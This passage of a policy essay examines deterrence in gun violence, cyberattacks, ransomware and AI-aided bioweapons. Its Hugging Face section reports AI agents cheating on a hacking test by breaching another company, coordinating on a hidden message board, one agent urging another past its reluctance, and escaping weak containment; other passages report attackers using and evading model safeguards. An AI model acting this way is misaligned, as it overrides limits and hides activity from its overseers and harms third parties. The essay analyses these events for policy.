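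Theft puts legal guns into criminal hands. People who carry guns often leave them in cars, where thieves find them. A study of a North Carolina county, cited by Donohue and colleagues, found that permit holders were nearly four times as likely as similar people without permits to have a gun stolen, though some of those without permits presumably had no gun to steal. If the 35 per cent increase in gun thefts in the 47 cities applied across the country, right-to-carry laws would have led to over 100,000 extra thefts in 2015. Donohue, Cai and colleagues (2025) consider theft a likely cause of the rise in violence and are less sure about policing in *Why do right to carry laws increase violence?*, the published version of the work. An earlier draft estimated that the two together might explain at least 30 per cent of the rise, which leaves much of it unexplained.

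Criminals who think their victims might be armed may also bring guns themselves and be quicker to use them. Only 40 per cent of robberies in the 47 cities involved a gun, so many robbers could still start carrying one. Chassang and Padró i Miquel found the same problem with intermediate weapons, which can make each side more afraid of being caught unprepared.

Quarrels can also become deadlier. The Nation's *Actually, Guns Do Kill People* describes a 2013 case in Ionia, Michigan, in which two drivers stopped after one had tailgated the other. Both had permits to carry concealed guns, and they shot each other dead. Each man could punish the other, as the polite-society slogan requires, but neither knew the other was armed until it was too late. Concealed guns protect strangers because nobody knows who has one, but that also means they give no warning to someone about to start a fight. Openly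 carried guns would give that warning, but they would also show robbers who is unarmed.

These studies don't test universal carrying. In 2024 about 8 per cent of American adults had a permit, not counting people who carried without one in permitless states. Even if every permit holder always carried, a robber who chose victims at random would meet one only about once in twelve attempts. Robbers might behave very differently if nearly everyone were armed. But there would also be far more guns to steal, and far more traffic disputes would involve armed people, so we can't assume the benefits would grow faster than the harms.

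### Guns at home

Gun carrying and gun ownership are separate measures. A law can increase the number of guns carried in public without increasing the number owned, as seems to have happened at first in Parker's states, and a country can have many guns that rarely leave the house.

The economists Philip Cook and Jens Ludwig studied gun ownership and murder in 200 large American counties from 1980 to 1999. The United States has no national register of guns, so they estimated gun ownership from the share of suicides committed with guns. They found that a 10 per cent increase in gun ownership led to roughly 1 to 3 per cent more murders, and that most of the additional murders were committed with guns.

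Morral, Agniel and colleagues (2024) reported a less certain result in *Household Firearm Ownership and Firearm Mortality*. They followed groups in every state from 1990 to 2018 to see whether guns or deaths increased first. They estimated that after eight years, the groups with the most guns would have 0.33 more gun murders per 100,000 people than the groups with the fewest, if both started at the same level. The uncertainty range was 0.20 fewer to 0.78 more, so the data are compatible with a small benefit or a substantial harm. High murder rates came before slight falls in ownership, which is evidence against the theory that guns and murder go together because people buy guns when murder rises.

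The result for suicide was much clearer. The groups with the most guns could expect 1.93 more gun suicides per 100,000 people after eight years, about a quarter of the national rate. More than half of American gun deaths are suicides. Deterrence doesn't prevent these deaths, so any benefit from it has to be weighed against them when judging everyday harm.

Burglary should be a good test of deterrence, because a burglar who enters an occupied house may meet an armed owner. Gun-rights advocates point out that American burglars break into occupied homes less often than British ones. Cook and Ludwig compared American counties instead, which avoids many of the differences between the two countries. They found that burglary tended to be more common where more people had guns, and that burglars there were no more likely to choose empty houses. One possible reason is that guns are valuable and easy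 to sell, so they attract burglars as well as frightening them.

Studies of individuals can show who bears the risk within a household. *Homicide Deaths Among Adult Cohabitants of Handgun Owners in California* (Studdert and colleagues, 2022) followed 17.6 million adult non-owners for up to 12 years. Nearly 600,000 of them began living with a handgun owner. Those people were 2.33 times as likely to be murdered as people who lived with non-owners, and about seven times as likely to be shot dead at home by a spouse or partner. Women made up 84 per cent of the victims of those shootings.

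The risk to any one person was still small. The Los Angeles Times' *California adults who live with a gun owner face twice the risk* (2022) reports about four extra gun killings per 100,000 people over five years. The households may also have differed in ways the researchers couldn't see. For example, a violent man may be more likely to buy a gun but would be dangerous without one. But if guns protected households from intruders, killings by strangers should have been rarer in those homes. Stanford Medicine's *Californians Living With Handgun Owners More Than Twice As Likely To Die* (2022) reports that the researchers found no sign of this, and that such killings seemed slightly more common, though the difference could be chance.

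### Albania and Switzerland

Albania suddenly came close to universal access to guns in 1997. Many Albanians had put their savings into pyramid schemes, and when these collapsed, crowds and gangs looted more than half a million weapons from the army's armouries, in a country of about three million people. Most estimates put deaths that year at around 2,000, or more than 60 per 100,000 people. Gangs took over several towns. Everyone could retaliate, but in the north some families resumed blood feuds, in which retaliation prolonged the killing because each death obliged the victim's relatives to kill in return.

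Albania's police and army were also collapsing when the armouries were looted. The country would probably have become more violent even if the armouries had stayed locked, so we can't tell how many of the deaths the looted guns caused. Some people presumably took a gun only because their neighbours had one and nobody else would protect them.

Switzerland has roughly 28 civilian guns per 100 people, and many men keep an army rifle at home during their years of military service. It has only about one murder a year for every 200,000 people, roughly a tenth of the American rate. Guns still kill people there, often within families. *Incidence and Risk Factors of Homicide–Suicide in Swiss Households* (Panczak, Zwahlen and colleagues, 2013) found that between 1991 and 2008, 85 people were murdered by a member of their household who then committed suicide, most often with a gun.

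The looters in Albania took about 18 weapons per 100 people, fewer than the Swiss own, yet the Albanian death rate that year was over a hundred times the Swiss murder rate. The number of guns therefore can't explain most of the difference. Switzerland is rich and well policed, and its gun owners acquired their weapons gradually, often with military training.

Switzerland is also not a good example of armed citizens deterring one another in the street. Swiss citizens generally have to pass a test and show a specific need for protection to carry a loaded gun in public, so few do. Swiss law is much closer to the discretionary licensing that American states abandoned than to the right-to-carry laws that replaced it.

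## Cyberattacks: who has been restrained and who has not

Software for breaking into computers has been spreading since the 1980s. Its users have ranged from bored students to intelligence agencies, so we can compare which of them have shown restraint.

### From a student's mistake to leaked weapons

On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself from one computer to the next. A design mistake made it copy itself so often that machines ground to a halt. It reached roughly 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet, and estimates of the cost ran from $100,000 to $10 million. Morris had a promising career to lose, but that didn't stop him because, by his own account, he didn't expect to do any harm. Investigators identified him within days, and a court later gave him three years' probation, community service and a fine of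 about $10,000. The most lasting response was defensive. The Pentagon's research agency paid for a centre at Carnegie Mellon University where people could report flaws and warn one another.

The costs were far higher in 2017. That April, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools it had obtained from the US National Security Agency (NSA). Microsoft had released a fix for the most dangerous flaw a month earlier, but many owners hadn't installed it. In May, North Korean hackers used one of the tools in WannaCry, which locked more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and demanded payment to unlock them. It disrupted a third of English hospital trusts, and the British health department put the cost at £92 million. Within hours, Marcus Hutchins, a 22-year-old British researcher, found a way to stop the attack.

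In June, Russian military intelligence used the same tool, along with others, in an attack called NotPetya. It was meant for Ukraine but spread to companies around the world, including the shipping line Maersk, which lost up to $300 million. The White House later estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion.

The NSA had kept these tools to itself and lost control of them anyway, which supports Howard's warning that restricted capabilities leak. But their publication also gave North Korea, a poor and isolated state, a weapon that it used within a month. The American government publicly blamed North Korea about seven months after WannaCry, and Russia about eight months after NotPetya. American prosecutors eventually charged a North Korean programmer and six Russian officers, all of them in their own countries, where the United States could not arrest them.

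### States hold back from the worst attacks

The political scientists Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness counted 110 publicly known cyberattacks between rival states from 2001 to 2011. The attacks involved only 20 of 126 pairs of rivals, and most did little harm. In *Cyber War versus Cyber Realities* (2015), they concluded that states restrain themselves, partly because an attack can provoke retaliation, hurt civilians or give the victim a tool to copy. Their count leaves out attacks that victims hid or never noticed, and it ends before NotPetya. Restraint is also hard to distinguish from inability in their data, since some of those states had few capable hackers at the time.

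Jon Lindsay (2015) argued in *Tipping the Scales* that small cyberattacks are common and very large ones rare because attribution gets easier as attacks get bigger. An ambitious attack takes more preparation, which gives the attacker more chances to make a revealing mistake, and the victim will spend more on finding out who did it. Suppose a proper investigation costs $1 million. A dentist who has lost $20,000 won't pay for one, but a government whose power grid has failed will, and it can also use its spies. If investigators catch one culprit in a thousand after small thefts and nine in ten after blackouts, someone who causes a blackout is 900 times as likely to be punished as someone who commits a small theft. Lindsay concluded that deterrence works against the attacks a society most needs to prevent, but usually fails against smaller ones.

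*Cyber Persistence Theory* (2022), by Michael Fischerkeller, Emily Goldman and Richard Harknett, argues that below that level states constantly break into one another's networks to spy, steal and gain an advantage, but stop short of attacks that might provoke an armed response. Chinese hackers seem to fit this description. In 2024 American agencies reported that a group they call Volt Typhoon had got into the networks of energy, water and transport organisations, in some cases at least five years earlier. The agencies thought the group was preparing to disrupt them in a future conflict. If so, its restraint could end when a war starts.

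Russia has been less careful with Ukraine than with NATO countries, which can threaten it more seriously. In December 2015 its hackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for several hours. In the decade that followed, nobody publicly traced a comparable blackout in a NATO country to Russia.

Some apparent restraint may exist only because hacking is often a poor weapon. In *The State of Ransomware in Q3 2026*, Connolly (2026), who works for a security company, points out that Iran used drones to attack Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates in March. Russia has also used physical strikes on Ukrainian data centres. Both countries have experienced hackers and were already at war, so fear of starting a war can't explain why they chose physical attacks. Connolly thinks AI-assisted hacking may not yet work very well in real conflicts. They may also have chosen physical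 strikes because the damage is harder to undo. Amazon said it couldn't restore access to the resources and data hit in the drone attacks.

Connolly also reports that between July and September, hackers attacked dozens of water, wastewater and energy facilities in at least 12 American states. Iran is a prime suspect, but investigators haven't established who was responsible. If it was Iran, that would fit Lindsay's argument, because the source of many small disruptions is harder to identify and punish than the source of one disaster.

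Attribution does not do much to deter a state with little left to lose. Garcia (2025), in *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto*, cites an estimate by the research firm Chainalysis that North Korea took about $2 billion of the more than $3.4 billion in cryptocurrency stolen that year, or about 59 per cent. Investigators have named North Korea as the thief many times, but other countries already impose heavy sanctions on it and are unlikely to use force against a nuclear-armed state over stolen money.

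### Criminals in safe countries

Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. An early version arrived on floppy disks in 1989 and told people to send money to a post office box in Panama. The business grew quickly in the 2010s, when cryptocurrency let gangs collect payments from anywhere without using a bank. Criminals then began to specialise. Some write the software and rent it to others, and some break into companies and sell the access. According to The Record, the average price of access to a victim fell from about $1,400 in 2023 to $439 in 2026.

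The research firm Comparitech counted 2,627 claimed ransomware attacks between July and September 2026, or about 29 a day (Coker, 2026, *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks*). Most claims come from the gangs, who sometimes exaggerate and often don't list victims who pay quickly. The number of attackers is also growing. In the same quarter, the ten largest groups accounted for less than half of the activity that the security company Check Point observed (Davison, 2026, *Ransomware reaches record highs in Q3*). The police therefore can't stop most attacks by breaking up a few big gangs.

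Many of the gangs operate from Russia, which doesn't extradite its citizens and rarely prosecutes them for robbing foreigners. They often design their software to avoid computers in Russia and neighbouring countries. This suggests that the threat of punishment does deter them when it comes from the government they live under.

A gang can also get into trouble by doing too much damage. In May 2021 a gang called DarkSide attacked Colonial Pipeline, which carries almost half the fuel used on the American east coast. The company closed the pipeline for several days, and petrol stations ran dry. It paid a ransom of about $4.4 million in bitcoin. DarkSide said that it only wanted money and would vet its partners' targets in future. It soon said it was shutting down, and American agents recovered most of the bitcoins. The following January, Russia arrested 14 alleged members of another gang at America's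 request, but such cooperation largely ended when Russia invaded Ukraine a month later.

Police pressure can also backfire. When the FBI seized websites belonging to the gang ALPHV in December 2023, the gang lifted its ban on attacking hospitals. Two months later, one of its partners crippled Change Healthcare, which handles payments for much of the American medical system. The company's owner paid a $22 million ransom. The attack cost the owner about $3 billion and exposed the records of roughly 190 million people.

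Governments have tried to coordinate their response to ransomware through the Counter Ransomware Initiative, a coalition that the United States launched in 2021. The coalition met quietly in Singapore in October 2026. In *Is the Counter Ransomware Initiative Keeping Up With Ransomware?*, Pérez-Alonso (2026) questions whether it has enough momentum to do so.

Private victims rarely retaliate. American law forbids them to break into an attacker's computers, and a 2017 bill that would have allowed some retaliation never passed. The ban makes sense because criminals often attack through computers they have hijacked, so a company that hit back might shut down a school or a clinic. A company also has little to aim at when a gang has no offices or customers, and it has its own business to protect. Most of the benefit of punishing a gang goes to the people it would have attacked next, so each company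 has a reason to leave the punishment to others.

### Patches, backups and shared warnings

Punishment does little against criminals, but most computers remain usable partly because victims have become harder to extort. TechRadar's *Ransomware payments drop to record low, even as attacks surge* reports Chainalysis's finding that ransomware incidents rose by 50 per cent in 2025 while the share of victims who paid fell from 62.8 to 28 per cent. The gangs collected about $820 million, though Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* says this total could reach $900 million or more as investigators trace further payments. The average attack earned almost 40 per cent less than in 2024, or about a third less if the total reaches $900 million.

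Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) reports similar behaviour. Coveware advises victims of extortion, and nearly 80 per cent of its cases between July and September ended without a payment. Among those who paid, the median payment was $400,000. The security company Sophos found that 48 per cent of victims paid, but it counted only those whose data the attackers had encrypted. A business that can't open its files has a stronger reason to pay than one that still has its files but fears a leak.

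Backups protect companies even when nobody has caught the attacker. Maersk rebuilt its network after NotPetya using a copy of vital records in its Ghana office, which had survived because a power cut had taken the office offline. Gangs have adapted by stealing data and threatening to publish it, which backups can't prevent. But victims have little reason to trust a thief's promise to delete the data. Chat logs leaked from the Silent Ransom Group this year exposed several companies that had paid it to keep their cases secret, according to Coveware.

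These defences work better for large organisations. Sophos found that 46 per cent of organisations with 3,001 to 5,000 employees stopped an attack before criminals could encrypt data or demand money, compared with 34 per cent of those with 100 to 250. Recovery cost victims an average of $1.7 million. Some of the harm is permanent. A 2024 attack on a company that runs blood tests for London hospitals contributed to a patient's death.

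Patching is the weakest of the defences because it is slow. Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations took about 55 days after patches came out to repair half of the flaws that attackers were known to exploit. Mass attacks typically began within five days of a patch. WannaCry struck 59 days after Microsoft patched the flaw it used, and still found many computers unrepaired.

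Slow patching hasn't been disastrous, partly because attackers have ignored most flaws. Jay Jacobs and colleagues studied about 76,000 flaws published between 2009 and 2018 and found evidence of attacks using only about one in twenty. Turning a flaw into a working attack took skill and time, and attackers usually had easier ways to make money. If AI can do that work with little human skill or time, attackers can use many more of the flaws, and slow patching will become more dangerous.

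Open scrutiny of code can stop an attack before it starts. In March 2024 a Microsoft engineer, Andres Freund, noticed that logging in to a test machine took half a second too long. He traced the delay to a hidden back door in XZ Utils, a free program that came with many versions of the Linux operating system. Somebody had spent more than two years winning the trust of the program's volunteer maintainer to insert the back door. Freund issued a public warning before most computers had received the altered version. Nobody has publicly established who was responsible, but people could remove the back door without knowing that.

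This was partly luck, since Freund wasn't looking for a back door. Making code public doesn't guarantee that anyone will check it. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in free software that protected much of the web's traffic, was publicly visible for two years before researchers reported it in 2014.

### Attacks with the help of AI

Most of what we know about how attackers use AI comes from the companies that sell it. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who had used its model Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and to write the ransom demands. That November it reported that Chinese state hackers had used Claude against about 30 companies and government agencies. It estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Only a few of the attacks succeeded, and Claude sometimes fabricated results.

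Claude's safeguards failed to prevent these attacks, but Anthropic could see them and close the accounts. Nobody could have done that if the attackers had run an open-weight model on their own computers. Published cases therefore come mainly from models whose owners can monitor them, and may be a poor guide to how often attackers use open-weight models. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) relies on the same kind of evidence when it notes growing signs that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in real attacks.

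Evidence about open models is weaker. International Business Times' *Hackers Are Hiding More Malware Instructions On Blockchains* (2026) reports that malicious entries on public blockchains rose from about two a day to more than 11 after powerful open models came out. The models may have helped, but hackers could also have been copying a trick that worked.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that early polling of experts suggests AI may favour attackers, at least in the short term. Zhang explains that an attacker needs only one way in, while defenders have to guard against all of them and can't fully trust unreliable AI tools. For example, a thief can keep retrying a tool that fails nine times in ten, but a hospital can't let that tool change its live systems. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model suggests that defenders could gain the advantage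 in the longer run, provided that they repair flaws about as fast as they find them.

### The Hugging Face incident

The two companies' own statements confirm most of what the press reported about the breach of Hugging Face in July 2026.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes a weekend intrusion by a system of AI agents. The agents had reached some internal data and credentials, but the company found no sign that they had tampered with the public models it hosts. It had told the police but didn't know who was responsible or which model the agents used. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own models and that they had been trying to cheat on a hacking test, for which it had switched off some of their safeguards.

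In August, OpenAI published a longer account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). An experimental model that OpenAI had never planned to release was mainly responsible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed on their secret message board were among those 198. One agent paused, reasoning that it shouldn't harm real infrastructure without permission, but another then told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes. An independent review by the research institute METR found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

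OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI's admission came five days after that disclosure. Hugging Face had detected the attack but did not know who was behind it until OpenAI told it. A gang or a hostile government would have had no reason to do the same.

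Hugging Face confirms that it first tried commercial models, which it doesn't name, but their safeguards blocked its requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then used GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours rather than the usual days. To remove the intruder, the company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials.

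Some security researchers were less impressed by the agents. Connolly suspects that such announcements are partly marketing, and quotes Hutchins, the researcher who stopped WannaCry, as joking that OpenAI had blocked the agents' path to the internet with "a wet paper bag". Poor containment may explain how the agents got out, but not how they then broke into another company through flaws that its own security team hadn't found.

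Supporters of wide access can point out that safeguards obstructed the victim while the attacker worked without them. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said that safety requires "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". In *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, Willison (2026) calls the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure. The open model Hugging Face used was probably weaker than the one that attacked it, so defenders may not need the best models for this kind of work.

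However, Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". OpenAI has since added the company to a programme that gives approved defenders access to OpenAI's models for security work, which may prevent the same problem next time.

Opponents can point to OpenAI's warning that many other models, including open-source ones, will soon have comparable abilities. OpenAI could trace the agents in its own records, stop the test and cut off access to the model, but that last step would have been pointless if the weights had been public. Fear of retaliation wouldn't have prevented the attack, since nobody at OpenAI had ordered it or knew it was happening.

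OpenAI has customers, money and a reputation to lose, and after the attack it delayed some of its training runs and began isolating its tests more strictly. Delangue said he believed there had been no malicious intent, and The Record expected the case to raise questions about liability. Making developers pay for the damage their agents do would give them a reason to be careful. But it would work only on developers that investigators can identify and courts can reach, and many ransomware gangs have evaded both for years.

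## Biological weapons: what limits use when retaliation cannot

Owning a deadly germ would not protect anyone the way a legal right to hack its attackers might help a company deter a few criminals. After an outbreak, the victims might not know who caused it, or even that anyone did. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic's report on abuse of its models, notes that a deliberate release of chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, would be hard to tell from a natural outbreak. An attacker who wants to kill most of humanity, and expects to die too, has no reason to fear a second disease. Few people would believe a threat to retaliate with a contagious germ, because the germ would spread through the victim's own country and every neutral one. If everyone had such germs, there would be many more possible attackers and hardly any more deterrence.

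### Why most states gave them up

States differ from lone attackers because a country they attack can retaliate with bombs, sanctions or nuclear weapons. According to a policy analysis reported in ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026), cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but other countries mostly have to deter a state programme.

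Armies also had practical reasons to dislike these weapons. Germs act slowly, their effects depend on the weather, and they can infect the side that uses them. The United States ended its offensive programme in 1969, when it already had thousands of nuclear warheads. A treaty banning biological weapons came into force in 1975.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. According to Anthropic, most of the programme's thousands of researchers thought they were doing basic or defensive work. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people.

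Governments could also change their minds about how useful the weapons are. *Biosafety and biosecurity challenges during the COVID-19 pandemic and beyond* describes a think tank's scenario in which many states adopt biological weapons as a deterrent after seeing the damage done by Covid-19. In another of the think tank's scenarios, states cooperate because they fear the next pandemic.

### What smaller attackers have managed

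The history of biological attacks in *How to solve AI biosecurity* includes a 1984 case in which followers of the guru Rajneesh contaminated food in ten Oregon restaurants. They made 751 people ill but killed nobody. Health officials at first blamed careless food handling, and the truth came out about a year later, when the group fell apart.

The Aum Shinrikyo cult had far more money and several trained scientists. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) cites an estimate that the cult spent about $60 million in today's money on weapons of mass destruction. It tried several times in the early 1990s to kill people with biological agents and, as far as anyone knows, failed every time. It then turned to nerve gas and killed 13 people with it on the Tokyo underground in 1995.

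The deadliest recent case is the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people and made 17 others ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an American army laboratory, had sent them. He killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, and some experts still doubt the case against him. If the FBI was right, the attacker was an insider with years of training and access to a professional laboratory.

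Investigators took almost seven years to reach that conclusion. Meanwhile, according to CTC Sentinel (2026), the letters had greatly influenced the thinking of President Bush and his war cabinet, some of whom were pressing for an attack on Iraq. When nobody knows who is responsible, the threat of retaliation may fail to deter an attack, and retaliation may hit the wrong country.

These cases fit Alexander's observation that the median attack by a non-state group kills nobody. No such group is known to have caused an epidemic. This is reassuring about the past, but there have been few serious attempts, and we need to know why.

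### Rare motives and scarce skills

One explanation is that hardly anyone wants to kill people at random with a disease. In the Combating Terrorism Center's *A View from the CT Foxhole*, the bioengineer Drew Endy names an inherited taboo against biological weapons as one of the main obstacles to their use. Experience inside laboratories also supports this explanation. In discussions with scientists from more than 30 Swiss institutes, described in *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research*, only one scientist had been involved in a case of suspected deliberate misuse.

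The other explanation is that biological weapons are difficult to develop. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley studied the American, Soviet, Iraqi and South African programmes as well as Aum's. The programmes achieved little militarily for their cost, which Righetti puts at $35 billion for the Soviet Union and $700 million for the United States. Much of the knowledge required is tacit, meaning that people learn it by practice and from colleagues and can't easily write it down. Secrecy adds to the difficulty because managers who can't check the work have to trust what their subordinates tell them, as Eukaryote Writes Blog explains in a summary of the book. Kathleen Vogel argued similarly in *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013) that intelligence analysts pay too much attention to materials and published instructions and too little to the people who have to make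 them work.

If biological attacks have been rare because attackers lack the skill, making that skill easy to acquire should lead to more successes. It should also lead to more attempts, because some people who now choose guns or bombs would have another option. If attacks have been rare because few people want to carry them out, they should stay rare.

But how rare attacks are depends on how many people have the skill. Righetti estimates that about 150,000 people have a doctorate in laboratory biology. Suppose, roughly, that this number has been constant for 25 years and that one of them, the sender of the anthrax letters, has carried out a deadly attack. That is one attack per 3.75 million person-years. If 20 million people gained the same skill and were just as likely to misuse it, there would be about five attacks a year. A single case is very weak evidence for any rate, and the letters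 killed five people, not millions. Still, the example shows that the small number of murderous experts is less reassuring if many more people gain their expertise.

### Which actors carry most of the risk

Sandberg and Nelson (*Who should we fear more*, 2020) asked whether biological danger comes mainly from the many people with few resources or from the few actors with a lot. They modeled an attack as a chain of steps that must all succeed, and combined each actor's intent with its power, meaning its resources. Power is very unequally distributed, and they concluded that a biological disaster would probably come from a powerful actor, even though weaker ones are far more numerous.

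The invented figures below show how this can happen. Each attack has four steps with the same chance of success, so the chance of completing an attack is that chance raised to the fourth power.

| Group | Number | Attempts a year | Chance of passing each step | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | 1,000,000 | 10 | 10% | 0.001 |
| Trained scientists | 10,000 | 0.1 | 50% | 0.006 |
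| Well-funded organisations | 20 | 0.1 | 90% | 0.066 |

Amateurs make 98 per cent of the attempts, but the organisations account for 90 per cent of the expected successes. If a new tool raised the amateurs' chance at every step from 10 to 50 per cent, their expected successes would rise from 0.001 to 0.625 a year, and they would then account for 90 per cent of the total. Their expected successes would increase 625 times because the fivefold improvements at each step multiply.

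If the tool helps with only three steps and the fourth stays at 10 per cent, the figure is 0.125, so one obstacle that the tool can't remove prevents four-fifths of the amateurs' successes. As Montague (2023) notes, Sandberg and Nelson accepted that their conclusion might not hold if one step was much harder than the others.

Righetti used this kind of model to estimate the yearly chance that an attack by "lone wolves", meaning groups of up to five people with no organisation behind them, causes an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths. He put it at 0.15 per cent if the attackers had little help from AI. If AI let another 10 per cent of science graduates make a virus as complex as influenza and helped them plan an attack, he estimated, the number of capable people would rise from about 89,000 to 981,000 and the yearly chance to about 1 per cent, or nearly 10 per cent over a decade.

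Righetti's estimate of the risk rises less than the number of capable people because he thinks the newcomers would be much less inclined to try. His figures for intent are judgements, and his range for the higher risk is 0.15 to 13 per cent a year. Six biosecurity experts and five skilled forecasters who reviewed the model gave a middle estimate of 0.6 per cent, slightly lower than his. Righetti left out states and larger groups, the actors Sandberg and Nelson thought most dangerous.

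### Trials of AI help for beginners

In early trials, AI gave people little help with tasks related to biological weapons. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews an OpenAI test with 100 participants, in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild advantage over the internet, and a RAND exercise in which AI made no significant difference to the quality of attack plans. By 2025 the results were less reassuring. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares such studies, lists a trial in which people with Claude Opus 4 did 2.53 times as well as those without it. The International AI Safety Report 2026 records that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices.

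AI greatly helps people with biology work that can be done at a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those who could use AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet. Novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken. The models often scored higher on their own than novices did using them, so people who learn to use them well could gain more.

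The largest laboratory trial found a much smaller effect. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They had no teacher or written instructions and attempted five tasks that model stages in making a virus. About half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the best models from three companies, with the safety filters switched off.

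Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). AI users did somewhat better at most individual tasks, particularly growing cells. The researchers pooled all the results and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model.

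So few people finished that the trial would probably not have detected even a doubling of the odds of success. It also left out finding materials, setting up a laboratory and joining the stages together, which a real attacker would have to do. Still, one in fifteen beginners without AI completed the core tasks in eight weeks, so the skills aren't out of reach for a determined amateur who has a good laboratory.

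### Why AI didn't help more

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) uses the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models to dispute the trial's apparent evidence that practical skill is the main obstacle. One task began with choices that people could make on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 AI users as having chosen correctly, of whom only 12 succeeded, which suggested that most had failed at the bench. According to the notebooks, only 29 had used a combination that could have worked, so the success rate at the practical stage might have been as high as 41 per cent, not 21.

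Bad advice from the models explains part of this, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. The 41 per cent may be too high for beginners in general, because people who completed the planning may also have been more careful in the laboratory. But the trial no longer shows that poor laboratory skills were the main reason for failure, and its results are a poor guide to what a beginner could do with a current model.

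Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026) that the word "tacit" lumps together very different abilities. A beginner can learn basic manual techniques in weeks, as thousands of high-school students do each year for competitions, but learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They think the simplest kinds of misuse need only the basic skills. If they are right, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's history explains why ambitious weapons programmes disappointed their governments but is less reassuring about someone with much more modest aims. However, Aum's aims were also modest at times, and it still failed.

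Companies continue to run smaller tests before releasing models. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial that compared its new model with Kimi K3, which anyone could already download. The participants only wrote plans, and too few took part for a statistically significant result. The comparison also measures only how much danger one release adds to the last, so the total could become large even if each release added a little.

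### What people have tried to do with AI

In its September report, Anthropic published five cases in which people used Claude for biology that could support weapons development. The users were working scientists, most of them linked to state research programmes, and their subjects included bird flu, relatives of smallpox, and toxins. They reached Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic banned the accounts, but one group returned within days and set up another company's more permissive model to answer the questions Claude refused.

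Anthropic doesn't claim that these scientists meant harm, and the same experiments could lead to vaccines. Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), by the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina, is less careful and introduces the cases as people trying to use AI to do harm. In NTI's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* (2026), David Stiefel advises neither dismissing the findings nor overreacting to them. The cases are consistent with Sandberg and Nelson's emphasis on powerful actors, but they are weak evidence about lone attackers, who might use an open-weight model that no company can monitor.

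The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026) starts from the premise that a major attack has already happened and examines which mistakes by developers, distributors and governments led to it. It ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major cyber, chemical or biological attack with AI may occur. Such predictions are useful because people on both sides of the debate can explain almost any outcome afterwards. They concern the form the first attack will take, so they can't be used to estimate how likely an attack is.

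Survey probabilities can be hard to interpret. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts, who put the chance of a catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks in the next five years above 10 per cent, even with practical precautions. However, the survey defined a catastrophe as either a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and a few very bad cyberattacks could cause losses that large without an epidemic. The survey therefore doesn't contradict Righetti's much lower figures for epidemics.

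### Reasons for doubt

People have predicted home-made germs since at least 2003, but no amateur has yet caused an epidemic. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, a 2014 paper, quotes a 2003 article that described the home molecular laboratory as "not far off" and a 2008 article that imagined people of average intelligence creating new organisms in their garages.

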